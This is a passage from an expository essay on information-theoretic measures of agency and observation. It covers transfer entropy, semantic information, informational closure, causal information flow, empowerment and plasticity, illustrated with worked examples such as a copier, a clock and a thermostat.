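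James and colleagues attribute the problem to conditioning on the system's past, which removes the information that the system's past and the environment both supply, but also adds *synergistic* information, which exists only when the two are combined. Transfer entropy is then the sum of the information unique to the environment and this synergistic information. They would reserve the word "flow" for information that one source alone accounts for, though they acknowledge that there is no broadly accepted way to measure it. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) checks for synergy using a variant called intrinsic transfer entropy. If it equals the ordinary transfer entropy, synergy is not a concern.

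The measure can also be too low. Suppose two people each set a switch at random, and a lamp comes on a second later if the switches differ. Neither switch alone helps predict the lamp, even given the lamp's past, so the transfer from each switch is zero. Conditioning on the other switch gives 1 bit for each, but adding these gives 2 bits of influence on a lamp with only 1 bit of uncertainty. Treating both switches as one environment gives the correct total of 1 bit.

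James and colleagues extend the criticism to directed information, which they describe as essentially a sum of transfer entropies. But they don't object to using transfer entropy to measure how much one series reduces uncertainty about another. In the push-button case, the person does affect the lamp, since a press always changes what the lamp does next. The mistake is to think that a bit has moved from the person into the lamp and is now there.

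The balance equation gives the same result. Before the press, the lamp has no information about it, and the transfer is 1 bit. The forgotten term is also 1 bit, because the old and new states together would show whether there was a press. The lamp therefore ends with 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A lamp that kept a record of its previous state would retain the whole bit. A system that has to use the information it takes in must also retain it, and transfer entropy does not measure how much its later state retains.

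### Scrambling what comes in

Transfer entropy doesn't distinguish useful information from useless information any more than mutual information does. Kolchinsky and Wolpert handle this as they handled the information present at the start, by scrambling it and seeing whether the system's viability suffers. This time they leave the starting distribution alone and change the dynamics. Normally the system's next state depends on its present state and on the environment. In the fully scrambled version it depends only on its present state:

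p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, yₜ) is replaced by p̂(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ)

The new probabilities are averages over the environments that a system in that state might be in. The environment still responds to the system as before, so the intervention blocks only the information the system takes in. Repeating the step up to time τ gives a scrambled history, and the viability lost by then is the *viability value* of the transfer entropy. As with stored information, partial scrambling by coarse-graining identifies the part that affects viability. *Observed semantic information* is the smallest amount of transfer that leaves viability unchanged.

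Their example is a system that starts with no information about which of two places, A or B, has the food. It registers the food's location in its first step, then goes there. When the transfer of information is scrambled, the system still registers A half the time and B half the time, but regardless of where the food is. It then finds the food only half the time, so the 1 bit of transferred information is semantic.

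The test shows what a system relies on, which may differ from what it gains by having a sense. Suppose the bird with two glimpses goes where they agree and chooses at random when they don't. If the period starts between the glimpses, scrambling affects only the second. The scrambled glimpse still agrees with the first 82% of the time, but only by chance, whatever the food's location. The bird's success falls from 90% to 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.5, or about 83%. Without the second glimpse, it would still have succeeded 90% of the time.

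### Is it observation?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert define observation in terms of observed semantic information, which is information that a system acquires dynamically and uses to maintain its own existence. They want to distinguish observation from the correlation that builds up whenever physical systems come into contact. Transfer entropy alone can't make this distinction. Tani (2026), in *Directional information transfer between interacting Brownian particles*, simulated two particles that jostle in a box and repel each other. The particles transfer information in both directions, with a net transfer from the heavier to the lighter, though neither senses anything. By the same reasoning, being fed, warmed or hit by a stone counts as information transfer, because the environment changes the system's next state.

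The viability test excludes some of these cases. Scrambling a single step doesn't change the overall distribution of the system's next state, only which systems end up in which environments. If falling stones injure one animal in ten, one in ten is still injured after scrambling. Unless the animals' later survival depends on which environment they are in, just as many survive, and the injury contributes no observed semantic information.

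Other cases do count as semantic information. Suppose an animal is fixed to a rock, eats whatever drifts onto it and does nothing else. Half of the places always have food and half never do, and an animal dies if it misses two meals in a row. After two mealtimes, half of the animals are dead. Scrambling gives each animal an independent even chance of each meal, so only a quarter miss both and die. Because scrambling changes viability, the whole bit of transfer counts as semantic, the same amount as for the system that registered where the food was, although this animal has registered nothing in order to act on it.

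In this case the viability value is negative, because scrambling saves lives. Requiring a positive value for observation would exclude a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert want to include such cases because they hold that semantic information should be able to be mistaken.

A more direct remedy would be to count only what enters through the system's sensors. Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately avoid dividing a system into sensors and effectors, or brain and body, because some systems may have no such division. This lets them apply the measure to any system, but it makes it hard to distinguish taking in information from taking in food. The distinction itself can also be unclear, since an animal that moved on whenever it was hungry would be using a missed meal as information about the place.

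### What Kolchinsky and Wolpert say about agency

Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe an autonomous agent as a system far from thermodynamic equilibrium that actively maintains its own existence. To do so, they write, agents "must typically observe" their environment and adjust their responses to suit it. They contrast agents with passive structures that also maintain themselves, such as Bénard cells, the regular patterns of circulation that appear in a fluid heated from below. These passive structures arise wherever the conditions are right.

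The word "typically" leaves room for exceptions, and so does the definition of agency that Kolchinsky and Wolpert tentatively suggest later in the paper. Under this definition, a physical system counts as more of an autonomous agent the more semantic information it has, so agency comes in degrees. The definition does not require the information to be observed. A bird flying blind with a good map would score high on stored semantic information and zero on observed semantic information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert expect organisms to have high levels of both, and they note that the literature on autonomous agents has mainly discussed observed information. They leave it to future work to decide which measure best identifies agents.

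Adding the two scores together would not answer the question. The bird described earlier remembers only whether its food is beside a flag, and a coin toss decides the flag's position. Scrambling either the bird's memory or its sight of the flag lowers its success rate from 100% to 50%, and scrambling both lowers it no further. The bird needs both the stored and the acquired information, so its success cannot be divided into a separate share for each.

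Information can also flow from a system to its environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a person with an artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood glucose and delivers insulin as needed. The person's survival depends on information taken in by the device, which is part of the person's environment. They suggest measuring this as semantic information in the transfer from system to environment. If that measure counted toward agency, a person could score highly because of observations made by something else.

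## Systems that match their surroundings while taking in nothing new

A system can match its surroundings perfectly and still have a transfer entropy of zero, as in Schreiber's alternating row of numbers. Two very simple systems show that, when this happens, the surroundings may or may not still affect the system.

Suppose an environment alternates between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides which comes first. A copier takes on the value the environment had one step earlier. A free-running clock, started in the same state as the environment, switches between 0 and 1 at every step whatever the environment does.

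The clock always has the environment's present value. The copier is one step behind, so it always has the opposite value, which is just as informative. Each system therefore has 1 bit of mutual information with the environment. Each has zero transfer entropy, because its present state is enough to predict its next one.

Now someone reaches in at step 3 and flips the environment from 1 to 0. The environment goes on alternating from its new value.

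| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (flipped) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The copier takes on the flipped value at step 4 and is again the opposite of the environment from then on. The clock continues as before, so it stays out of phase permanently. If a second coin toss decides whether the flip happens, the copier still has 1 bit of mutual information with the environment afterwards, while the clock has none.

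The copier also takes in 1 bit at step 4 in that case, because its state no longer predicts what it will copy next. The environment could influence the copier all along, but before the flip it had done nothing that the copier's state didn't already predict. Only an intervention can therefore distinguish the copier from the clock. Biehl, Salge and Polani (2014) stress in *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* that measures of this kind are purely observational.

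### Informational closure

Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost gave this condition a name in 2006. Write Sₙ for the system's state at step n and Eₙ for the environment's. A system has *informational closure* when

I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ) = 0

Biehl and colleagues loosely describe an informationally closed system as one that can be described without referring to its environment. Systems theorists often use "closed" in a stronger sense, to mean that a system has no inputs or outputs. Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2023) start from this definition in *A Systems-Theoretical Formalization of Closed Systems* and note that perhaps only the whole universe satisfies it. The copier doesn't satisfy it, because it has an input that determines everything it does, but it is still informationally closed.

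Bertschinger and his co-authors were interested in cognitive systems, which supposedly reduce the inflow of information by modelling their environment. An animal that can predict the tide exactly learns nothing when the water comes in on time. But low inflow alone is a poor sign of a model. A clock that starts in a random phase has no inflow either, and it matches nothing. To exclude such cases, they defined *non-trivial informational closure*, or NTIC:

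NTIC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ) − I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ)

The first term measures how well the environment's state predicts the system's next state. The second term, which is subtracted, measures how much of this is new to the system. The copier and the in-phase clock both score 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and the randomly started clock scores 0 − 0 = 0. A copier in an environment of independent coin tosses scores 1 − 1 = 0, because each toss is new to it.

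Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2020), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, call the two ways of reaching closure *modelling* and *passive adaptation*. A system that models its environment runs on its own internal dynamics, as the clock does. Passive adaptation, which the copier uses, works only if the system's sensors make no random errors. Suppose the copier misreads the alternating environment one time in ten. Its match falls to 0.531 bits, and it takes in 0.211 bits at every step because its last reading may have been wrong. Its NTIC is therefore 0.320 bits, while the clock, which reads nothing, still has 1 bit. Chang and colleagues argue that wherever the environment is more predictable than the observations of it, a process can achieve higher NTIC by modelling the environment than by copying its observations.

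### Two measures of autonomy

The same quantity turns up in work on a different problem. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, wanted to pick out individuals, such as cells or colonies, from measurements over time, without assuming in advance where each one ends. They start with the information that system and environment jointly have about the system's next state. One can divide it up in two ways:

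I(Sₙ, Eₙ; Sₙ₊₁) = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ) + I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ)

I(Sₙ, Eₙ; Sₙ₊₁) = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ) + I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ)

The first line credits the system with everything that its own state predicts. This amount, I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), is the measure of autonomy that Krakauer and colleagues write as A∗. The second line credits the environment with as much as possible and leaves the system only the remainder, I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ), which is a second measure of autonomy, A. Since both lines add up to the same total,

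A∗ − A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ) − I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ) = NTIC

The examples so far, together with the lamp whose push-button someone presses or leaves alone at random, come out as follows.

| System | Match with environment | Inflow | A∗ | A | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock started in phase | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copier, alternating environment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock started at random | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
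| Copier, coin tosses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push-button lamp | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The two clocks have identical mechanisms, but A assigns one of them no autonomy because its environment happens to predict the same thing as its own state. A∗ assigns both clocks the same autonomy, but it also assigns a full bit to the copier, whose state comes entirely from outside. Both measures reflect whether a system's state carries over to the next step, but neither shows what drives the system. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009) reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems.

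*The information theory of individuality*, the 2020 version of this work, associates A∗ with organisms and A with colonies, whose members share little information with their environment and regulate themselves through ongoing interaction. It interprets high NTIC as nature dominating nurture, meaning that the system has innate information about its environment and needs less from interaction. This interpretation fits a clock built to run in phase but not the copier, which has the same NTIC and gets its state from the environment at every step. High NTIC therefore can't show that a system's information is innate.

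A numerical example in the same work raises a similar problem. The system and the environment each have two possible states. A system that closely follows a randomly changing environment has a large inflow. If the environment has a memory, the inflow is low and A∗ is high, which *The information theory of individuality* describes as the system adapting to its environment and internalising the flow. With the settings used, the environment keeps its previous value about 98% of the time, so a perfect copier would take in only 0.13 bits per step, compared with 1 bit from a random environment. But the system responds by the same rule in both cases, and it takes in less only because the environment with a memory is easier to predict.

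*The information theory of individuality* also states that a system with minimal inflow is completely insensitive to its environment and not really adaptive. If true, this would strongly support the view that adaptive systems need continuing inflow, but the copier is a counterexample. Its inflow is zero, yet it follows a flip within one step. The paper itself states elsewhere that closure doesn't require causal independence, only that the system's state already predicts the environment's influence.

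### A learner that never becomes closed

Neither the clock nor the copier learns anything about how its environment works. Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, calculated what happens to a system that does. In their model, the environment produces independent outcomes with fixed probabilities, like repeated tosses of a coin that may be biased. The learner has a probability distribution over the possible biases and updates it by Bayes' rule after every toss. This only requires adding 1 to its count of heads or of tails, because the two counts determine the distribution.

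Biehl and Kanai compare the learner's state with the entire history of tosses, not just the latest one. The NTIC then equals the entropy of the counts minus the entropy of a single toss. For a fair coin, this is 0 bits after one toss, 0.5 after two, about 1.03 after four and about 3.37 after a hundred, and it grows without limit. But the inflow stays at 1 bit per toss, so the learner never becomes informationally closed, no matter how good its model is.

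Modelling an environment can reduce the inflow of information only as far as the environment is predictable. Even a perfect model of a fair coin can't predict the next toss, so a learner that records every toss keeps taking in new information. The tosses do reveal less and less about the coin itself. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the first toss provides about 0.28 bits of information about the bias, and the hundred-and-first provides about 0.007. The alternating environment, by contrast, can become fully predictable. A learner that knows the rule needs only one observation to find the phase, and can then keep track of the alternation without taking in anything more.

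Biehl and Kanai intended the example partly as a sanity check, since a measure meant to detect modelling should at least detect a learner that ends up with the correct model. NTIC does detect it, but the calculation doesn't refer to beliefs about a coin. The learner's dynamics are those of a counter, and its counts amount to a model only when interpreted as one.

They also tried to measure how much the learner's beliefs change using a version of NTIC for single observations. This failed because the score depends only on how often the latest outcome has occurred in the observed sequence, and leaves out whatever the learner had stored before the sequence began. If two learners see the same ten coin tosses, but one has already watched a thousand tosses of that coin, their scores are identical even though the experienced learner's beliefs hardly change.

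### When there is less to learn

Closure, in which a system matches its surroundings while taking in nothing new, is a problem for the view that an agent must keep gaining information. Suppose two animals feed on the same shore at low tide. One has to keep checking the water, while the other has learned the tides so well that it would learn nothing new from checking. If an agent had to keep gaining information, the second animal would have become less of an agent by coming to understand its surroundings better, which seems wrong.

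In work on control, Conant and Ashby present a theorem that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, and so must be a model of that system. The theorem doesn't show that a regulator can do without input. But if good regulation requires a model, and having a model reduces how much new information a regulator takes in, then in predictable surroundings the best regulators may be the ones that learn least from moment to moment.

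Someone who thinks agency requires current exchange could answer that the second animal still looks at the water, even though it learns nothing. The copier likewise reads its environment at every step. This reply keeps the requirement of continuing contact with the environment but gives up the claim that the contact must provide new information. It is safer to require that an agent be *able* to take in information. The second animal meets that requirement because it is still looking and would notice if a storm delayed the tide.

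### Closure and consciousness

Chang and colleagues' theory of consciousness requires closure. They begin with the puzzle that people are not aware of what their individual neurons are doing. Single neurons are noisy, but coarser descriptions of the brain, such as a neuron's average firing rate over some interval, are much more stable. The current state of a coarse-grained process may then predict its future so well that knowing the detailed state of the neurons adds nothing. *Symmetry as a common origin of hierarchical emergence and abstraction* uses a similar condition to identify large-scale descriptions that lose no relevant information about their own future.

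Chang and colleagues propose that a process is conscious if and only if it meets two conditions. It must be informationally closed with respect to everything at the finest level of description, including the neurons that make it up, and it must have positive non-trivial informational closure (NTIC) with respect to its environment. The content of consciousness at any moment is the state of the process, and the level is the process's degree of NTIC. On this view, reflexes are largely unconscious because noisy sensory input drives them directly, which prevents closure. Planning and imagination tend to be conscious because they rely on internal dynamics that can run without new input.

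Because the in-phase clock meets both conditions, the theory awkwardly implies that it is conscious, with a level of 1 bit. The theory implies the same of the copier. Chang and colleagues accept that some passive systems could be conscious if their sensors were deterministic. They also admit that when two independent processes each meet the conditions, the combined process does too, so the theory can't yet determine whether there is one consciousness, two or three. They knew of only two relevant studies, both of salamander retinas and neither designed to test NTIC. *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness* objects that most information-based theories, including that of Chang and colleagues, don't explain how information becomes experience.

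Even if the theory is true, it is about consciousness rather than agency, because its two conditions don't require a process to act on anything or to have ends of its own. The clock has complete closure but does nothing to its surroundings. This counts against extending the treatment of reflexes to agency, even though people don't usually count a reflex as something they did intentionally.

### How closure begins and ends

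The usual reply to the argument from closure is that a closed system may owe its match to earlier exchange. If the copier starts in a random state, it takes in 1 bit at its first step and nothing after that, so someone who observes it only from the second step onward sees only closure. Conant and Ashby say that a brain forms models of its environment "in learning", so an animal that now needs little information may have needed a great deal before. This reply supports past exchange as the usual explanation of closure, but it doesn't show that closure requires past exchange. For example, the clock got its phase from whoever set it and has never taken in any information itself.

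Closure may also end when the environment changes. If the alternating environment occasionally repeats a value, the clock goes out of phase and has no way to recover. Chang and colleagues suggest that a system could keep its information accurate by opening a channel that lets in only enough to correct the divergence. If the environment repeats a value at one step in a hundred, the system needs an average inflow of about 0.08 bits per step to keep following it exactly. With a good model, the system would therefore need over 90% less new information than it would to follow a series of coin tosses, but it would still need some.

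Data on living cells suggest that closure can be temporary. *Community First Theory* analysed small groups of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. Soon after division, 97% of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. By the time there were eight cells, 27% had entered what the paper calls an information-closed regime, in which each cell's future was effectively self-determined although the cell was still correlated with its siblings. The coupling partly returned before the next division. The paper reports an NTIC near zero for these closed cells, but the definition above would make it positive, so the paper's figures are not directly comparable with those for the clock and the copier.

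A defender of closed agents, which take in no new information, can accept that changing environments require correction but deny that agency itself requires it. In a perfectly regular environment, a system with the right model would have nothing to correct. The need for new information would then depend on how unpredictable the environment is, so the same agent could need it in one environment and not in another.

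## The capacity to be influenced by the environment

Telling the copier from the clock required an intervention, which transfer entropy doesn't include. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006; published in a journal in 2008) builds intervention into its measure.

### Setting a value instead of observing it

Ay and Polani start from how hydrologists track a river. Hydrologists add a dye that the river doesn't normally contain, then look for it downstream. To track information, an investigator injects randomness at one point, choosing randomness that has no other source in the system. If a later variable carries information about that randomness, the information must have come from that point.

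Write do(a) for setting a variable A to the value a by hand, as opposed to finding it there. To measure the *information flow* from A to B with a third variable S held fixed, the investigator sets S to some value s. The investigator then sets A at random, with the frequencies it would have had once S was fixed, and calculates the mutual information between A and B:

flow(A→B | do(s)) = Σ p(a | do(s)) p(b | do(a), do(s)) log₂ [ p(b | do(a), do(s)) / p̄(b) ]

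Here p̄(b) is the average probability of b over all settings of A. The final figure is an average over the values of s.

Setting A by hand cuts it off from whatever normally controls it, so common causes no longer produce a correlation. When the lamp and the toy share a hidden coin toss, the flow from lamp to toy is zero, although the transfer entropy is 1 bit per minute.

Prediction can also miss an influence. Suppose two clerks each copy down the result of the same coin toss, and an alarm rings if their copies differ. The alarm never rings, so nothing carries information about it. But if someone fixes one clerk's copy at heads, the toss decides whether the alarm rings, and the flow from toss to alarm is 1 bit. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) treats prediction and causal effect as separate quantities, measuring the first with transfer entropy and the second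 with Ay and Polani's flow.

One drawback of the new measure is that it requires either an experiment or a known mechanism. Another is that information flows don't simply add up. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) notes that the measure can't be expected to obey the usual rule for splitting information into parts.

Ay and Polani apply the measure to two versions of a pair of processes much like the copier and the clock. Each process copies the other's last value in the first version and inverts its own in the second. Both versions produce the same alternating sequences and have zero transfer entropy, but Ay and Polani report a flow of 1 bit in the first and zero in the second.

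The flow still depends on how much the source normally varies. If the environment is always 0, setting it "with its usual frequencies" means setting it to 0 every time, and the copier's flow is zero. For this reason, Ay and Polani describe their measure as one of the "visible" contribution of a cause. The copier would still follow the environment if it changed. To measure that, the investigator has to choose the source's frequencies too. The largest mutual information obtainable in this way is the *channel capacity*.

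| System and environment | Transfer entropy (bits per step) | Information flow (bits per step) | Capacity (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier, coin tosses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copier, alternating | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copier, constant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock, any of these | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Empowerment

Researchers first applied capacity to agents in the outward direction, from what an agent does to what it later observes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for a general-purpose drive that could guide an animal or robot without a goal made for the occasion. They noticed that sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options. Their measure of options, *empowerment*, is the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to the sensor reading that follows:

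empowerment = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ)

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as covering both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control. Suppose a bird can fly to any of four trees and can tell on landing which one it is in. Its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If two of the trees look the same, its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In complete darkness, with nothing else to tell the trees apart, its empowerment is zero, although it flies as well as before.

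In this definition, the agent commits to the whole sequence of actions in advance, which is open-loop control. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, let the agent choose each action based on what it has observed so far. Actions and observations then influence each other, so he replaced mutual information with the directed information from actions to observations. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that the closed-loop value is never smaller than the open-loop one, because the agent can still use a fixed sequence and the whole series of observations includes the last one.

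Capdepuy's measure can be larger than the original. Suppose the person with the push-button lamp decides twice whether to press, and sees the lamp after each decision. Knowing only the two decisions doesn't help predict the lamp's final state, so the original measure gives zero. Capdepuy's gives 1 bit, because once the person has seen the lamp the first time, the second decision determines what they see next.

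Both versions describe what an agent in that position *could* do. Capdepuy stresses that the agent's actual controller doesn't enter into it.

### Plasticity

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) reverses the empowerment measure to quantify how much observations can influence actions. In the paper's set-up, a system and its environment take turns emitting symbols. The system's symbols come from a finite set of actions, and the environment's from a finite set of observations. An agent is any rule that gives the probabilities of the next action for every possible history. The definition doesn't treat stored information separately, so a bird that starts with a map has a different rule from a bird that starts without one.

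Ordinary directed information requires two sequences of equal length that both start at the beginning. Abel and colleagues wanted to ask, for instance, how observations in one week affect actions in another, so they defined a *generalised directed information* for any two windows of time. For observations from moment a to b and actions from moment c to d, it adds up one term for each action Aᵢ in its window:

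I(observations from a to b that precede Aᵢ ; Aᵢ | observations before a, actions before Aᵢ)

Each term measures how much the observations in the window improve a prediction of the action for someone who already knows the earlier history and the system's own previous actions. An agent's *plasticity* is the largest total that any environment in a chosen set 𝓔 produces:

plasticity(λ, 𝓔) = max over e in 𝓔 of I(O from a to b → A from c to d)

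where λ is the agent's rule. Plasticity in a given environment is above zero exactly when, at some step, knowing the observations reduces the uncertainty about an action. It follows that an open-loop agent has zero plasticity in every environment, however elaborate its plan. So does an agent that always does the same thing or acts by tossing its own coin, and one whose actions depend only on how much time has passed or on what it did before. The clock belongs in this group. The copier doesn't, which shows that a system can be plastic without any randomness of its own. Adding environments to the set can raise an agent's plasticity but never lower it.

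### One budget for two directions

Swapping the words "action" and "observation" turns every agent in this set-up into an environment, and vice versa. Abel and colleagues conclude that an agent's plasticity is identical to its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment is identical to its environment's plasticity. They illustrate this with two poker players, Alice and Bob, each of whom is the other's environment. Having more chips lets Alice make more bets, which raises both her empowerment and how much her play can influence Bob's.

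They also prove that the two quantities compete. Massey's conservation law still holds for the generalised measure, so the bits that flow in and the bits that flow out over the same two windows are shares of one total. That total can't exceed what either sequence could carry:

plasticity + empowerment ≤ min(observation steps × log₂ |O|, action steps × log₂ |A|)

where |O| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations and actions.

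Abel and colleagues describe a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides whether the light is on. In the rightmost room, the lever fully controls the light. In the rooms between, the lever works with a probability that rises from left to right, and when it doesn't work, a coin toss decides. For a simple numerical version, suppose each lever has an "on" and an "off" position and the mouse sets it at every step.

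| Room | Lever works | Most empowerment (bits per step) | Most plasticity (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | never | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | half the time | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Far right | always | 1 | 0 |

On the left, the light can give the mouse new information at every step, but the mouse can't affect it. On the right, the light shows only what the mouse has just done, so a mouse that stays there will never find out if the coin slowly becomes biased. The limit applies only when learning and control are measured over matching time windows, so a mouse could spend the morning learning on the left and the afternoon controlling the light on the right.

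### The thermostat

Abel and colleagues speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if it has both non-zero plasticity and non-zero empowerment. They leave a full analysis to later work. The "only if" half matters most to whether stored information is enough, because it would deny agency to any system that acts on a fixed plan.

A thermostat is an obvious test of the "if" half. Suppose that every minute it switches a heater on or off and then takes a reading. The reading is "warm" nine times in ten when the heater is on, and "cold" nine times in ten when the heater is off. The thermostat switches the heater on after "cold" and off after "warm".

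The thermostat's plasticity is 0.469 bits per minute, because someone who knows only its past actions has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the last reading, and that reading determines its next action.

The thermostat's empowerment depends on which definition is used. If empowerment means the most influence that *any* controller could have through that heater, it is 0.531 bits per minute, and the thermostat is an agent. If it means the directed information from this particular thermostat's actions, it is zero. Past readings already determine what the thermostat will do, so its actions add nothing to a prediction of the next reading, even though the heater warms the room. The same is true of any agent that follows a deterministic rule. Under this second definition, a faulty thermostat that occasionally switched at random would have some empowerment while a reliable one had none, so the definition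 can't be the right way to tell agents from other things.

So the proposal needs the first version, which counts what the thermostat's position makes possible. A thermostat jammed at "on" has the same empowerment because it is connected to the same heater, but it has no plasticity, so it fails the proposal's test.

One could accept that a working thermostat is a minimal agent, or require that an agent learn as well as react. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) notes that high plasticity may be mere reactivity, and proposes reporting it alongside a measure of how much the system's internal parameters change. Abel and colleagues similarly suggest a variant of plasticity that measures how much observations influence the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The thermostat's policy never changes, so its plasticity in that sense is zero. But requiring learning would also exclude an organism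 whose fixed responses keep it alive.

The mirror result creates a more serious difficulty, because within any pair, each system's plasticity is the other's empowerment. If having both makes the thermostat an agent, it makes the room one too, and the forest is as much an agent as the bird. Abel and colleagues cite Barandiaran and colleagues for the idea that a system without either capacity probably lacks agency. But Barandiaran and colleagues also require an agent to act for an end, which can distinguish the bird from the forest. If the end has to be the system's own, this condition also excludes the thermostat, because someone else chose the temperature. Plasticity and empowerment together are therefore not enough for agency, but plasticity could still be necessary.

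### An environment that could not vary

The necessary condition has a problem in deterministic environments, where each observation follows from the agent's earlier actions. Someone who knows the actions learns nothing from the observations, and Abel and colleagues show that every agent then has zero plasticity. An animal that watches a perfectly regular tide has no more plasticity than a clock, even if it would react at once to a late tide. If the laws of physics are deterministic, a condition that considered only the actual world, with its starting state fixed, would imply that there are no agents.

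Abel and colleagues reply that such an environment gives an agent nothing to react to, because the environment could not have been different. They add that a variant based on internal states could avoid the result. For example, an agent that can remember only five observations may be unable to predict what comes next by step seven, so the environment looks random to it.

Another answer follows from the definition, which takes the maximum over a set of environments. If the set includes a shore where a coin toss decides whether a storm delays the tide, the watching animal acts differently in the two cases, so its plasticity there is 1 bit, while the clock's is still zero. The maximum therefore distinguishes the animal from the clock even if the tide never actually comes late.

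But the capacity can be above zero only if at least one environment in the set involves some chance. Suppose the set contains two shores, one with a regular tide and one where the tide is always an hour later. Both are deterministic, so each gives zero and the maximum is zero. The difference between the shores doesn't count, because the definition only measures what happens within each environment.

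Choosing the set also means deciding which changes are relevant. Abel and colleagues suggest building it from interventions on a starting environment, as in experiments where researchers repeatedly scramble the labels that a learning system has to predict. The maximum doesn't depend on how likely each environment is. If the set contains every possible environment, a system counts as plastic if even one reachable observation would change what it does, so a clock wired to stop at a tune that nobody will ever play is plastic. If the set contains only the actual shore, the animal doesn't count as plastic. A set of changes that the system might realistically meet would fall between these extremes, but the theory provides no way to identify it.

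The set of observations also has to exclude physical damage. If hammer blows count as observations, even the clock is plastic. This is the same problem as earlier, when being hit by a stone counted as information transfer.

With a suitable set, non-zero plasticity amounts to the capacity for exchange, which the animal has even when it learns nothing new. Whether plasticity is zero also depends on the choice of windows. If a bird loses all its senses in mid-flight, its observations after the injury don't influence its actions after the injury in any environment. But if the bird learned where the food was by watching another bird hide it in September, the plasticity from September's observations to November's flight may well be above zero. Abel and colleagues' proposal doesn't specify the windows, so it could support requiring past exchange as easily as requiring present capacity.

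### Seeking plasticity

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, ask how a system would behave if plasticity were all it pursued. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a situation as the immediate gain from acting in the best way plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. Their immediate gain is the information that the new state provides about the next action, for someone who knows the previous state and action:

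I(Sₜ; Aₜ | Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁)

They prove that the equation has a unique solution and that a deterministic policy can achieve the best value. In a test with two states and two actions, the system ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and zero empowerment. They measured the empowerment of the policy itself, which one would expect to be zero for a deterministic policy, as with the thermostat.

In a larger test, a simulated agent could cross a bridge into either a room where it could move freely or one where every action took it to a random place. It headed for the random room, where it would always have something new to react to and no influence over where it went next. This counts against treating more plasticity as more agency, but it doesn't refute the proposed condition, which requires only that plasticity be above zero. Lucas and Precup call the work preliminary and acknowledge that their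 equation doesn't exactly match Abel and colleagues' definition, since policies with the same value can differ in total plasticity. They also keep the environment fixed, so their result doesn't help with choosing a set.

### An informational cost of agency?

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, approach responsiveness from another side. They wanted a way to monitor trained systems in use, and defined *bipredictability* from an observation S, an action A and the resulting observation S′:

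bipredictability = I(S,A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

Hafez and colleagues measure bipredictability, the fraction of the total information in an agent's observations (S), actions (A) and next observations (S′) that S and A together share with S′. This fraction can't exceed 0.5. They argue that it must be lower for an agent whose actions depend on its observations, because the overlap between S and A counts toward the total without helping to predict S′. They call the shortfall the informational cost of agency. Bipredictability averaged 0.33 in 21 systems trained to control a simulated running robot.

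That shortfall isn't a mark of agency, so it doesn't show that agents must respond to what they observe. Hafez and colleagues report the same reduction in mechanical systems that aren't agents, and noise in the environment also lowers the score, whether or not the system responds to anything. The overlap between S and A is mutual information, which doesn't show how the match arose. In the alternating environment, the copier and the in-phase clock each have 1 bit of entropy in S, in A and in S′, and S and A together predict S′ perfectly. Both therefore score exactly one third, although the clock has never responded to anything.

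## When a fixed plan fails and new information is needed

A clock that runs in phase with its surroundings doesn't need senses as long as the surroundings stay regular. But if a coin toss decides what happens next, the clock will be wrong half the time. For such cases, LuValle and colleagues prove a minimum on the information that must pass through a system for it to succeed at a task it can't predict.

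### A minimum for every link

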